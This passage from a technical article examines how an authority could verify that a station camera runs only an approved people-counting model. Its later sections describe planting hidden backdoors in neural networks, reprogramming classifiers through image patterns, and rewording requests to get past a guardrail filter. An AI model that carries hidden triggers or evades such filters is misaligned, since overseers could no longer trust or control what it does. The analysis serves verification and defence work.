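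Few small chips have a reliable clock, so a second version uses the verifier's requests to mark time. Suppose the verifier sends the numbers 101, 102 and 103 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the camera's record stands at 101. If nothing changes, all three reports contain 101. If the company replaces the software on Tuesday night and restores it before Wednesday's check, the circuit changes the record to 103 when Wednesday's request arrives. The verifier knows that something changed after Tuesday's check, but not what or exactly when. The numbers must never repeat, and the camera must confirm that each request comes from the verifier. Otherwise the company could send 101 itself and reset the record.

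RATA also updates the record at every restart, so the company can't hide a change by switching the camera off. The verifier can't tell a deliberate shutdown from a power cut, and would have to decide how many restarts to accept.

The clockless version adds less than 5 per cent to the chip's logic. It also speeds up most checks, because a device whose memory has not changed since the last full check needs to authenticate only the 32-byte record. A later overview, *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2024), reports that this takes roughly 50 milliseconds, compared with one second for a full check of 8 kilobytes.

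RATA has two drawbacks for cameras. A camera maker would need a processor that includes RATA's circuit, which was built on a reconfigurable chip. RATA also covers only program memory. That would include a small network compiled into the firmware, but not weights that the camera loads into working memory as data, the way the Wyze V3 does.

### Tying a result to a run

Even a perfect record of the memory doesn't show that the approved code ran or that it produced a particular count. A proof of execution is meant to show both. In *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices under Full Software Compromise* (2019), De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues presented what they believed was the first such system for very small chips. They called it VAPE, and later papers call it APEX.

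The verifier sends a fresh random number and names two areas of memory, one for the code and one for its output. The device runs the code and then computes

proof = MAC(secret key; random number, code, output, boundaries of both areas, EXEC)

A MAC, or message authentication code, works like a signature, except that the device and the verifier share the same secret key. EXEC is a single bit that only the added hardware can change. The hardware sets it to 1 when the code starts at its first instruction, and back to 0 if any of the following happens before the proof is complete:

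- The run stops for an interrupt, the signal that makes a processor drop one task to handle another.
- The processor enters the code anywhere but at its beginning, or leaves it anywhere but at its end.
- Anything changes the code, the random number or the boundaries.
- Anything except the code itself writes to the output area.
- Another component uses its direct access to memory while the code is running.
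- The device restarts.

Interrupts matter because these chips don't isolate programs from each other. If the counting program had found 14 people, other software could interrupt it, change the 14 in memory to a 3 and let it continue. The code would be unaltered and run to its end, but the count would be wrong. With APEX, the interruption sets EXEC to 0. The device can still compute a MAC, but the verifier rejects it because it expects EXEC to be 1. To get a valid proof, the device must run the code again from the start.

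APEX runs the code first and measures it afterwards, while the hardware makes sure nothing changes in between. An earlier design, SMART, measured the code before starting it, which guaranteed only that the code began to run.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues tried the system on a fire sensor that measures temperature and humidity. The code that the device proves it ran also reads the sensor's input pins, so other software cannot supply a false temperature. They added about 30 lines to an existing program. A proof took up to about 900 milliseconds when the code and output filled 8 kilobytes of memory.

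The shared key would be awkward at the station because anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one. If the authority gave a passengers' association the key to verify the counts, the association could also produce false counts that pass the check. A digital signature avoids this but takes more computation.

APEX does not protect against errors in the approved code. An attacker who finds one may be able to use an input to make the program run its own instructions in the wrong order, and the proof would still be valid. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) addresses this by adding instructions that log every jump the program makes, and the log becomes part of the proven output. The verifier can then look for jumps that the program should never make. A neural network repeats its inner loops so many times that logging every jump would probably be impractical for a camera.

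### VECODI

APEX targets chips with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, too little for most vision networks. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) brings proofs of execution to a somewhat larger chip that is already on sale and uses them for a neural network. The chip isolates its secure world with TrustZone-M.

VECODI involves four parties: a model provider that supplies the network and decides who may use it, a device that runs it, a model consumer that requests results, and a verifier that checks them. At the station, the approving authority could be the provider, the railway company the consumer, and a passengers' association the verifier.

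Kiri and colleagues run the network in a third environment, Shangri-La, between the secure and normal worlds. The secure world would protect the network, but any flaw in the inference program would then threaten the keys stored there, while the normal world would expose the network to all other software. Shangri-La relies on the secure world's ability to reassign memory between the two worlds while the chip is running. When the network is idle, the secure world claims its memory, so ordinary software cannot alter it. Just before a run, the secure world turns off interrupts and returns the memory to the normal world, where the network runs without access to the secure world's keys. Because the chip has only one core and interrupts are off, no other software can run until the network has finished.

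Five calls to the secure world control this environment:

1. **Provision** registers the network, usually in the factory. The secure world stores a hash that identifies the code and model, the provider's public key and, if part of the model is secret, the key to decrypt it. Only a trusted party can make this call.
2. **Authorize** sets who may request results and how many. The provider has to sign the instruction.
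3. **Create** recomputes the hash and stops if it differs from the stored one. Otherwise the secure world takes over the memory and decrypts any secret part.
4. **Execute** checks the consumer's signed request, runs the code once, erases its temporary data and, if the request asks for a proof, signs the result.
5. **Destroy** erases the decrypted data and gives the memory back to the normal world.

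A proof from the station camera would cover six fields:

| Signed field | Example | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Approved counting program, including the part that reads the camera | No other program produced the number |
| Run counter | 731 | The result is not a copy of an earlier one |
| Model identifier | People counter, package 12 | The program used the approved weights |
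| Public input | Image size and other settings | Nobody changed the settings |
| Output | 14 people | Nobody changed the number afterwards |
| Provider's public key | The authority's key | The authority supplied this model |

The code reads the picture from the camera and processes it in the same run. These fields don't include the picture, so the verifier can check the count without seeing anyone on the platform.

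### What the prototype achieved

Kiri and colleagues built VECODI on a development board with a 110-megahertz Arm processor. The board has 192 kilobytes of working memory for the normal world and 64 for the secure world. Their network, a small version of the image classifier ResNet, takes up 76.375 kilobytes and is too large to fit in the secure world. They kept its last three layers, about half of it, secret and left the rest readable.

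One run took 1,161.76 milliseconds, compared with 1,160.93 for the same network without protection, a negligible difference of 0.07 per cent. Signing the result took another 230.38 milliseconds, which Kiri and colleagues leave out of the comparison because any system that signs its results would need that time. A proven count would therefore take about 1.4 seconds, which is short enough for a camera that reports once a minute.

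VECODI also needs much less code in the secure world, where its calls take up 1,523 lines, compared with 34,865 for a design that runs the whole network there. The 1,523 figure excludes Provision and the existing secure firmware that VECODI extends, and it measures only how much code could endanger the secure world. The verifier still relies on the inference program for a correct count, and Kiri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the result if that program has a flaw.

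For a more realistic test, Kiri and colleagues sent the board pictures from a camera over a serial cable. Ten classifications took 1,428.42 milliseconds on average, compared with 1,427.57 without VECODI. They also tried several types of attack, testing each once. The hardware blocked ordinary software from reading the secret layers and from overwriting the protected code. The secure world rejected a repeated request, a request beyond the permitted number of runs and one with a forged model identifier. These tests show that the basic checks work, but not how well they would resist a persistent attacker.

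### When the operator is the adversary

VECODI assumes an attacker may control the consumer and all the software in the normal world, so it covers much of what the railway company could do. But it also makes three assumptions that matter at the station.

First, it depends on the model provider being honest. That is reasonable if the approving authority fills this role and oversees provisioning. If the company could provision its own cameras, it could register a face-recognition network and get valid proofs for it. A verifier could detect this only by comparing the model identifier and public key with values from the authority.

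Second, the provider's code has to read the right input correctly. Even correct code can establish only that the picture arrived through the expected port. In the case study, that port was a serial connection. The company could attach a computer that plays a recording of an empty platform and get a valid proof for a count of zero.

Third, VECODI excludes physical attacks other than reading the flash memory. Kiri and colleagues leave fault injection to separate countermeasures and cite the µ-Glitch work described above. If the company extracted the device's signing key, it could sign any count without running a network.

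The company would also decide when to request a count. The proof includes a run counter but not the time, so the company could run the network at three in the morning and present the result as the rush-hour count. It could also run the network several times and report only the count it preferred. The device accepts any counter value higher than the last, so a gap in the values would not prove that the company had withheld a result. The simplest remedy is to have the verifier request the counts, since Kiri and colleagues allow one party to be both consumer and verifier. The verifier would then know when it sent each request and could treat a missing or late answer as a failure.

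VECODI limits the number of runs to stop customers from copying a model by querying it too often. An authority could use the same limit to make companies update their cameras. It could permit 43,200 runs, enough for one count a minute over thirty days, and renew the permission only for cameras with current software. A company that declined updates would soon be unable to produce valid proofs.

None of this would show that only the approved network processed the pictures, because producing one proven count each minute leaves the processor free for more than 58 seconds.

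### Larger models

The prototype's network is tiny for camera software. An 8-megabyte model is more than a hundred times as large and would not fit in the chip's 512 kilobytes of flash memory. If running time grew in proportion to size, running that model once would take about two minutes. During that time, with interrupts off, the device could not respond to the network or save video. Kiri and colleagues suggest allowing interrupts by keeping program memory read-only and including in the proof a hash of the table that directs interrupts.

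Decryption also takes longer for larger models. Create took 19.32 milliseconds with 5 kilobytes of secret weights and 76.57 milliseconds with 39.5 kilobytes. The authority could avoid most of this delay by leaving the people counter's weights unencrypted, because the hash would still protect them from changes.

A faster processor would shorten the run, but camera chips that run Linux usually have several cores, and turning off interrupts on one does not stop software on the others. As long as the network's memory belonged to the normal world, another core could change the weights or the count. A neural accelerator with direct access to memory might do the same.

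VECODI therefore can't run unchanged on the station camera. On a larger chip, the people counter could run inside a TrustZone application or a realm and sign each count there, together with the hash of its weights and the verifier's nonce. The hardware's isolation would then take the place of disabling interrupts. If the accelerator performed the multiplications from unprotected memory, the isolated software would also need to check the results, for example with Freivalds' method. Zero-knowledge proofs can link a result to a model without relying on isolation, but they require much more computation.

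### Networks with a built-in fingerprint

*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) takes a different approach, in which the device runs only networks that carry a hidden fingerprint. The adversary is the customer, who might use the device for illegal or unauthorised purposes. This is unusually close to the situation at the station, although the aim is to protect the manufacturer's commercial interests.

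The manufacturer embeds the fingerprint by training the network a little further with an extra penalty:

total error = usual error + γ × mean squared difference between *f* and *Xw*

Here *w* is a list of averaged weights from a chosen layer, *X* is a secret random matrix, *f* is the fingerprint of a particular device, and γ sets how strongly the fingerprint counts in training. A network has so many weights that training can usually find values that satisfy both aims. The marked version of the image classifier VGG16 scored 91.23 per cent, compared with 91.20 before, and MobileNet's score fell from 85.83 to 85.75.

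When a network starts, a trusted execution environment (TEE) reads the marked layers, extracts the fingerprint and compares it with the stored one. The network stops if a single bit is wrong. The check repeats when the operating system reports a change in memory or a secure timer runs out. The marked layers make up only 10 to 13 per cent of the weights, so the check is fast. At one check per 100 images, it added 7.2 per cent to the running time on an Intel processor with SGX and 4.4 per cent on a graphics processor with a simulated TEE.

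If it worked against a determined owner, such a device would keep the face-recognition network from running at all, which a proof of execution does not do. But an SGX program runs only when the operating system gives it processor time, so an owner who controls the operating system can prevent the check. The secure world of an Arm chip can start the check from its own timer, but it must also be able to stop the processor or accelerator that runs the network.

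The fingerprint is weaker evidence than a hash. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights. DeepAttest averages them into 576 numbers and reduces those to a fingerprint, which had 31 bits in the experiments. Very different weights can produce the same 31 bits. Random noise soon damaged the fingerprint in Chen and colleagues' tests, but an owner would look for changes that preserve it. A network with the same marked layers and new weights everywhere else would still pass. Chen and colleagues shuffle the stored weights to hide which ones carry the mark, and the only forgery attack they consider is a brute-force search for the secret values.

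Other research gives little reason to rely on such secrecy. In 2019 Tianhao Wang and Florian Kerschbaum examined an earlier method that also hides a mark in the weights through an extra training penalty. They found that the mark changes the weights' statistical distribution enough for an attacker to detect it, estimate its length and overwrite it. In 2022 Nils Lukas and colleagues tested a range of watermarks for image classifiers and concluded that none was robust in practice. These studies mainly concern thieves who want to remove a mark. The railway company would gain nothing by removing it, because DeepAttest rejects unmarked networks, but if the company could locate the mark, it would know which weights it had to keep.

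A signed model package avoids the problem because its hash covers every weight and doesn't depend on a secret pattern. Hashing the whole file takes longer than reading a tenth of it, but a camera that keeps its model in protected memory only has to hash the file when it loads the model.

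## Making sure the images go nowhere else

A proof of execution shows that the approved people counter processed a particular picture. The limit on the station camera also requires that nothing else processed it, which a proof of one run cannot establish. Copying a digital image leaves no trace on the original, so the count and its signature would be the same even if the railway company also ran face recognition on the picture. The company could also use pictures that the counter never processed, since a sensor that delivers 15 frames a second produces 900 a minute, and a camera that reports once a minute may need to analyse only one of them.

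Attestation can support a negative claim in one case. If the measurement log lists every program the camera started, and the approved programs cannot start any others, a verifier can infer that no other program on that processor read the sensor. The inference fails once someone breaks into the running system, and it doesn't cover pictures that leave the processor or never reach it. To rule out a second use of the images, a verifier needs evidence that every path from the scene leads only to approved software. The company has at least four other paths:

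- Another program on the camera can read the sensor between two runs of the counter, or pick up a frame that the counter left in memory.
- A small circuit on the cable between the image sensor and the main chip can copy the pixels as they pass.
- The camera can send video to a server, as most surveillance cameras do anyway.
- A second camera, in the same housing or next to it, can film the platform independently.

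Encrypting the video would not help, because the owner would hold the key, as with Ucam. *Building a Privacy-Preserving Smart Camera System* (Beugin, Burke and colleagues, 2022) also assumes that the owner of its home camera can be trusted, and it does not consider tampering with the device. At the station, the same encryption would hide a forbidden video stream from an inspector monitoring the network.

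### Reserving the sensor for the TEE

On a chip with TrustZone, the manufacturer can assign the camera connection to the secure world, so that Linux cannot read the sensor. Raw pixels then usually pass through an image signal processor, which corrects colour and noise, and are stored in memory until the neural network reads them. But if any of these stages remains in the normal world, Linux can copy the picture there.

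The drivers for the sensor and the image processor then have to move into the secure world too, where a flaw in them could expose the pictures. *ProvCam* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) estimates that such a system for recording video would include about 100,000 lines of drivers, at least 231,000 lines of media software and 350,000 lines for the trusted operating system OP-TEE. A people counter would need less code, since it does not have to compress or store video, but it would still need the drivers.

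This arrangement stops other programs from reading the images and stops the camera from streaming them to a server, provided the secure world has no flaw that the company can exploit. It does not protect the cable between the sensor and the chip, which are separate components. Encrypting that connection would prevent copying there, and authentication would let the chip reject a substitute sensor. Liu and colleagues knew of no devices that authenticate their camera sensors in any form, except some Apple devices. The MIPI Alliance, the industry body that develops the usual camera connection, has published specifications for authenticating sensors and encrypting their data, initially for cars.

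### VERSA

Proofs of execution let a verifier detect a violation afterwards, when the pictures may already have leaked. *Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents VERSA, which is designed to prevent the leak. A small circuit added to the microcontroller blocks access to the sensor except during one run of one authorised program. The protection starts when the sensor's reading becomes digital, and it holds even if an attacker controls all the other software on the device.

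A trusted controller and the device share a secret key. A run works as follows:

1. The controller chooses a number higher than any it has used before, derives a one-time key from that number and the shared key, and computes a MAC over the program. This MAC is the authorisation token.
2. The device computes the same MAC over the program in its own memory. If the result matches the token, the circuit unlocks the sensor for that program.
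3. The program runs from its first instruction to its last. It reads the sensor and computes its result, which it can encrypt with another one-time key.
4. The program erases its working data. When it reaches its last instruction, the circuit locks the sensor again.

If other software tries to read the sensor, or an interrupt occurs during the run, the chip resets and erases its working memory before any ordinary program can start. If the authorised program changes after the check, the sensor locks until the controller issues a new token.

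The approving authority would have to be the controller, because the company could otherwise authorise face recognition. Counting once a minute would use 1,440 tokens a day, which the authority could send in batches. The company would gain little by hoarding them, since each token unlocks the sensor only for the approved program.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built VERSA on a reconfigurable chip. VERSA and the attestation system it depends on added 255 logic elements and 50 registers to the original processor, increases of about 14 and 7 per cent. The team tested it with three small programs, including ones for a motion sensor and a temperature sensor. At 10 megahertz, checking a program before it ran took 100 to 200 milliseconds. They also used software to check the circuit's design against 21 formal rules, which took almost four hours.

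These results are hard to extend to a camera. Like APEX, VERSA is for chips with about 64 kilobytes of memory. A 32-by-24-pixel thermal picture takes only 1,536 bytes at two bytes per pixel, but a 640-by-480-pixel greyscale picture takes 307,200 bytes. Cameras also normally move pictures by direct memory access, and VERSA resets the chip if any such transfer happens during an authorised run.

VERSA prevents images from leaking through other software, including any program that would send them to a server. Its security depends on the controller, the shared key, the added circuit and an authorised program without exploitable errors. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues exclude physical attacks, so the company could still tap the wires to the sensor.

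### Ditio

A camera can keep a record of when it used its sensor instead of blocking access. *Ditio* (Mirzamohammadi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example similar to the station case. People who rent a hotel conference room want to know that its wall-mounted cameras stayed off during their meeting.

The operating system controls a sensor by reading and writing small memory locations called registers. In Ditio, a hypervisor intercepts these reads and writes, records the relevant ones and then carries them out. TrustZone's secure world encrypts each block of the log, adds a MAC and numbers it. The operating system stores the blocks and could delete some, but gaps in the numbering would reveal the deletion. An auditor uses a checking program to ask, for example, whether the camera was on between two and three o'clock. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues proved mathematically that the program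 translates such questions correctly, provided its description of the sensor is right. For one phone's camera, that description took 13 lines of code.

The team tested the full design on an Arm development board with a USB camera. On a Nexus 5 phone, they had to put the recorder in the ordinary operating system because the manufacturer did not let outsiders change the more protected layers. Neither version noticeably reduced the frame rate, but the phone used up to 17 per cent more power while filming. The phone's log grew by 16 kilobytes a minute, or about 23 megabytes a day. The board recorded every access to the USB connection, and its log grew by about 10 megabytes a minute, which would be 14 gigabytes a day.

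Ditio would work best for a counter that switches its sensor on once a minute for a single frame. The log should then contain 1,440 short activations a day, and eight hours of continuous filming would stand out. An auditor could also compare the number of activations with the number of proven counts. But the log does not show which program read a frame after it reached memory, so a second program could copy it unnoticed. If the approved model tracks people across a line, the sensor is on all day, and an auditor can't use the log to distinguish permitted use from forbidden use.

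The verifier has to trust the hypervisor, the secure world, the device's manufacturer and the server that helps protect the logs. The company can refuse to hand over a log, which an authority would have to treat as a violation. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that Ditio cannot protect against added or hidden cameras when the assurance is for someone other than the device's owner. This limitation applies to both the people in the hotel room and the passengers on the platform.

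### ProvCam

Liu and colleagues designed ProvCam to prove that a video is genuine, and they also assume that the adversary is the camera's owner. To protect against a tapped cable, they put the sensor, the image processor, the video encoder and the signing key into one sealed package. During a trusted recording, the module ignores the main processor except for a request to stop. It then signs a hash of the finished video. Someone who replaces the sensor or alters data on the cable can no longer get a valid signature for the result.

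The module's trusted software has about 68,000 lines of code, compared with at least 681,000 for the TrustZone version. About 60,000 of the module's lines belong to a standard library, and only some of them end up in the finished program. To avoid including complete drivers, the manufacturer records the commands that ordinary drivers send to the hardware for one fixed setting, and a small controller in the module replays them. A people counter could use the same method, since it also needs only one setting.

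The prototype recorded 720p video at 60 frames a second with almost no loss of speed. It drew about 0.59 watts more than a version without the protection, which drew 5.27 watts. The protection would add an estimated 54 million transistors, compared with about 16 billion in a modern phone's main chip. But the team built the prototype on a development board with a separate sensor, so nobody has tested the sealed package. Liu and colleagues also exclude attacks that open the chip package, and they trust the manufacturer to install the keys and record the commands correctly.

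As published, ProvCam does not keep images private. It hands the finished video to the main processor, and in its normal mode it gives the operating system full control of the sensor. Because raw frames are large, the module also stores them temporarily in the device's ordinary memory. It uses hashes to detect any changes to the frames, but the hashes don't stop another program from reading them.

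A people-counting version would have to keep the frames inside the module, run the network there and release only a signed count. Liu and colleagues also built a variant that keeps raw frames in the module, which takes about 182 million extra transistors. Storing 8 megabytes of weights on the chip would take roughly another 400 million, at six transistors per bit. Both figures are small compared with 16 billion transistors. If the package resisted tampering, such a module would prevent images from leaking through other programs, the cable or the server, but it would not stop a second camera from recording the same scene.

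### Sensors that can send results without pictures

Sony's IMX500 already combines an image sensor with a neural accelerator. It has about 8 megabytes of memory for its firmware, weights and working data. The Raspberry Pi AI Camera, which uses the IMX500, launched at $70. According to Raspberry Pi's documentation, a small image processor in the camera module prepares the picture for the accelerator, which then outputs the network's results. The main computer doesn't need to run the network or receive a picture.

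But the sensor can also output pictures. In 2020, Sony advertised a choice of outputs, including results alone, a full picture or a selected region. In an ordinary design, the main processor sets the output, so an operator who controls that processor can change it. On Raspberry Pi's module, the operator would not even have to switch modes. According to an article on element14 Community, a site for electronics enthusiasts, the computer still processes the sensor's raw frame as it would with any other camera. Developers of libcamera, the open-source camera software for Linux, have also proposed a function that returns the pixels the on-sensor network received.

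An authority would therefore need a version in which the manufacturer has permanently disabled the picture output, for example with a fuse. It would have to find out from Sony or the camera maker whether such a version exists.

Disabling the picture output would not restrict which network the sensor runs. On the Raspberry Pi module, the computer loads the network into the sensor, and a compact face-recognition network has only about a million weights. Such a network commonly describes each face with a list of 512 numbers, which would take up 512 bytes at the sensor's usual precision. The company could compare these numbers with those of known people without receiving a picture. The sensor itself would therefore have to check the network's signature and sign the network's results. ProvCam has a signing key in the module but no neural network. Raspberry Pi's module can run the network, but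 its owner also gets the pictures.

Some cameras rely on a software rule alone to keep images on the device. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (Schappacher-Tilp, Kaehling and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system built with an IMX500 camera, a Raspberry Pi computer and a separate accelerator. The system doesn't use the sensor's own accelerator because the separate one is more powerful. The computer receives frames of 2,028 by 1,520 pixels, detects objects in them and then deletes each frame. Only a short text alert may leave the device.

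Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues argue that the system cannot transmit pictures because none remain at the transmission stage. That is true of the program as they wrote it, and it protects people from an honest operator's cloud provider. But the frames reach the computer's ordinary memory, and the team's demonstration shows the live picture on a screen. An operator could change the program to save or send the frames. To rely on the deletion, an outsider would need attestation of all the software that can read the frames.

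### A real camera in front of a screen

The company can also give the approved camera a false picture. It might do this to make a crowded platform look empty, or to hide face recognition. In a variation on the cuckoo attack, the approved camera in the cupboard faces a screen that shows live video from an unrestricted camera above the platform. The approved camera runs the right model and signs every count. If the screen is good enough, the counts are correct, and an inspector who compares them with the number of people on the platform would find nothing wrong.

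None of the sensor protections described above prevents this, because they cannot control the light entering the lens. Liu and colleagues leave the problem to future work and suggest adding a depth camera or a flash, either of which could reveal that the scene is flat. They also suggest looking for visual traces of the screen, but have not tested this. Some commercial people counters already use two lenses to measure depth, which would make a single screen easier to detect. The company could respond by placing a separate screen in front of each lens, but this would make the installation more elaborate.

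Someone can also bypass the lens and send a recording straight into the chip, as with VECODI's serial input. An authenticated connection to the sensor, or a sealed module like ProvCam, would make this much harder, but neither helps if the camera's approved software accepts images from another source.

### The Nikon certificates

Nikon ran into this problem in 2025, after an August update for its Z6III camera added support for C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of a picture's origin and edits. Within weeks, photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. Its multiple-exposure function can combine a new shot with an image already on the memory card. Horshack used it to add an image from a different camera and got a file with a valid Nikon signature.

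He did not need to extract the signing key or alter the camera's software, because Nikon's software treated the image on the card as part of a new photograph and the signing function worked as intended. In 2010, the security company ElcomSoft announced that it could extract the keys from a Canon system for proving that photographs were original, and use them to sign altered pictures. Better key storage would have helped Canon, but it would not have stopped the attack on the Z6III.

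A people counter could have the same fault if its approved software contained a test mode that reads pictures from a file, or a function that analyses recorded video. The company could then choose the input, and the measurements and signature would still be correct. An authority can prevent this by approving only software whose sole source of pictures is the sensor.

Nikon suspended its authentication service and then revoked the certificates issued for it. A signature made with the multiple-exposure trick looked the same as a legitimate one, so the revocation also affected photographers who had never used the trick. If a similar fault appeared in a widely used people counter, an authority might have to stop accepting reports from every camera running that software until operators installed a corrected version.

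## What an approved model can still be made to do

Horshack's Nikon trick needed no altered software, because the approved program already contained the function he used. A people counter can have the same weakness in its neural network. Even if every hash from the station camera matches, the signing key is safe and the images go only to the approved model, the railway company can still try to change the model's task through its settings or the picture. Whoever trained the model may also have given it an ability that the authority missed.

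### Settings and prompts

A hash of the weights covers only what the network learned in training. Other files determine how the camera uses it, like the settings files on the Wyze V3. Depending on the type of model, an authority would also need to measure these:

| Item | What a change could do |
|---|---|
| Class list | Make a general object detector report bags or wheelchairs as well as people |
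| Thresholds | Make the camera overlook most people, or react to every shadow |
| Cropping and scaling | Enlarge one ticket gate until a single face fills the picture |
| Watchlist | Replace the people whom a permitted recognition system looks for |
| Adapter | Give a large model a new speciality through a small extra file, while the main weights stay the same |
| Prompt | Give a different task to a model that takes written instructions |
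| Tokenizer, which turns text into numbers | Make the model read an approved prompt as different words |

The watchlist matters for devices that are allowed to recognise some people. Suppose the authority allows a camera on a staff door that opens for 200 employees. The camera stores their face data separately from the weights, so the company could replace it with the face data of 200 fare dodgers without changing the hash of the weights. The authority can't set one permanent reference value for the list, because staff come and go, but it could require a new signature for every version.

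Prompts matter most for vision-language models, which take both a picture and a written instruction. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) explains that older video software detects only the objects it was trained on, while users of these newer models can type what they want. His examples include asking for a text message when the dog jumps on the couch and "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". The weights are the same for both requests. He put the cost of analysing streamed video at roughly 10 cents an hour, and expected that such models might increasingly run without a connection to a large company's servers. He also quoted experts who found that most of these models struggled to count, so in early 2025 they would have been bad at counting people.

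If an authority approves a vision-language model, the measured package must include the prompt, and the camera must not accept any other text. Even then, the model may be able to read writing in the picture, so a notice on the platform wall could act as a prompt.

Earlier messages can also influence a model's answer. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for servers that signs hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the question, the answer and the whole conversation so far. With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the system increased the time for one answer from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, and for a conversation of 50 questions from 227 to 256 seconds. Nearly all of the extra time, about 29 seconds in both cases, was spent on hashing, mostly of the 15-gigabyte model.

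A manufacturer might prefer to let operators write their own prompts and have a fixed filter reject forbidden ones. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The signed report covers the filter and its settings, while the developer's agent and prompts stay private and unmeasured. Running in a TEE made the system about a third slower. The report proves that the filter ran, but one filter they tested caught only 54 per cent of unsafe messages. They also warn that a malicious developer can study an open-source filter and find ways around it. The railway company could likewise reword its request until the filter let it through, so a fixed prompt is safer.

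### Reprogramming a network through the picture

A narrow network has no prompt, but a pattern in the picture can have a similar effect. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) gave six image classifiers new tasks without changing any weights. The classifiers sorted photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard research collection. One new task was to count the squares, from one to ten, in a picture of 36 by 36 pixels. The team placed this picture in the middle of a 299-by-299-pixel image, filled the rest with a coloured pattern, and assigned the first ten ImageNet categories to the numbers one to ten. An answer of "white shark", the third category, meant three squares.

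They found the pattern by repeatedly adjusting it to make the assigned category more likely:

total error = −log(probability of the assigned category) + λ × (size of the pattern's parameters)²

The second term discourages extreme patterns, and λ sets its weight. One pattern then works for every picture in the new task. The method needs a network that combines its inputs nonlinearly. In a linear model, the pattern would add the same constant to a category's score for every picture, so it could favour one answer but not change how the model processed the picture.

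The reprogrammed classifiers counted squares with 97.6 to 99.99 per cent accuracy and recognised handwritten digits with 95 to 98 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they reached only 59 to 69 per cent. One classifier that had undergone adversarial training, a common defence against manipulated pictures, still recognised 97.5 per cent of the digits. Reprogramming mostly failed on networks with random weights. Five of the six scored between 10 and 45 per cent on digits, but the sixth reached 93 per cent.

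*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) describes later studies in which researchers made ImageNet classifiers sort DNA sequences and judge the sentiment of text. The paper says it is still largely a mystery when and why the method works. According to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), attackers can succeed when they control only a few of the pixels, or when they can send the network pictures but cannot see its weights. The attack can fail, and it works better on larger inputs and on networks where the same small change in the pixels shifts the output in a similar direction for many pictures.

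The railway company would have little use for reprogramming on an ordinary camera, where it could run face recognition as a second program. Reprogramming would be useful only if the approved network were the only program that could read the sensor. But then the company couldn't edit the pixels and would have to put the pattern in front of the lens, where focus and changing light would distort it. Recognising faces is also harder than counting squares, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that accuracy falls as tasks get harder. Reprogramming is therefore probably a minor risk for a people counter with a protected sensor.

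### Using the numbers inside the network

The company could instead use the network's intermediate calculations, leaving the network itself unchanged. Each layer passes a set of numbers to the next, and these often contain information that is useful for other tasks. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier research in which a simple linear classifier, trained on the internal numbers of an existing image network, could perform a new task.

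How well this would identify passengers depends on the counter. If a network was trained only to count, its last layers probably hold little information that distinguishes one face from another, although earlier layers retain more of the picture. A counter that tracks people is a greater risk, because some trackers describe each person's appearance in a list of numbers to recognise the same person in the next frame. The company might use those lists to follow a passenger from one camera to another by clothing and build, without using the face.

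The attack works only if the company can read the network's internal numbers. A TEE prevents this if the whole network runs inside it, but an accelerator that works in ordinary memory may expose the numbers. A diagnostic mode in the approved software that outputs them would also expose them.

### Functions hidden during training

A model's builder can train it to do a second task in secret. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) demonstrates this with a network that counts the faces in a photograph and gives one of five answers, from "1" to "5 or more". When a particular pixel is switched off, the same answers instead indicate which of four chosen people is in the photograph. The network counted correctly 87 per cent of the time and identified the four people with 62 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give about 25. An attacker could read the identifications from published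 attendance figures, without access to the running model.

At the station, the company would need a trigger the camera can see, such as a coloured sign on the platform. The builder could also leave out the trigger and have the network identify people all the time, but that would make the function easier to find.

*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020) shows how to hide a complete second network in the spare capacity of the first. An inspector without the secret key cannot feasibly detect it. But the hidden network works only after someone applies the key, so it should stay dormant on a camera whose measured software cannot accept a key.

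The strongest theoretical result is in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's definition, a backdoor has a secret key that lets its holder change the model's answer to any input by altering that input very slightly. The paper proves two kinds of undetectability, which depend on what the inspector can see.

If the inspector can only submit inputs and read the answers, a builder can hide a backdoor in any model. The altered model behaves like the original unless the fine details of an input contain a valid digital signature, in which case it changes its answer. To find even one input on which the two models differ, the inspector would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. This argument does not cover an inspector who can examine the model's code and weights.

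In two simple types of model, a backdoor can remain hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. One type uses random Fourier features, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer. The builder follows the normal training procedure and manipulates only its random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including lattice problems used in cryptography. They don't apply directly to the neural networks in cameras, which have many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues present these results as a proof of concept and leave other training methods as an open question.

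They also examine three remedies:

- The builder can prove that it carried out the training correctly, with random numbers that the inspector supplied or can check. This helps when the builder contributes only computing power, but much less when it also designs the training.
- The buyer can train the model a little further in the hope of damaging the backdoor. The backdoors based on signatures can survive this.
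- The buyer can add random noise to each input. This works only if the buyer knows how large the backdoor's changes can be, and too much noise would make the model useless.

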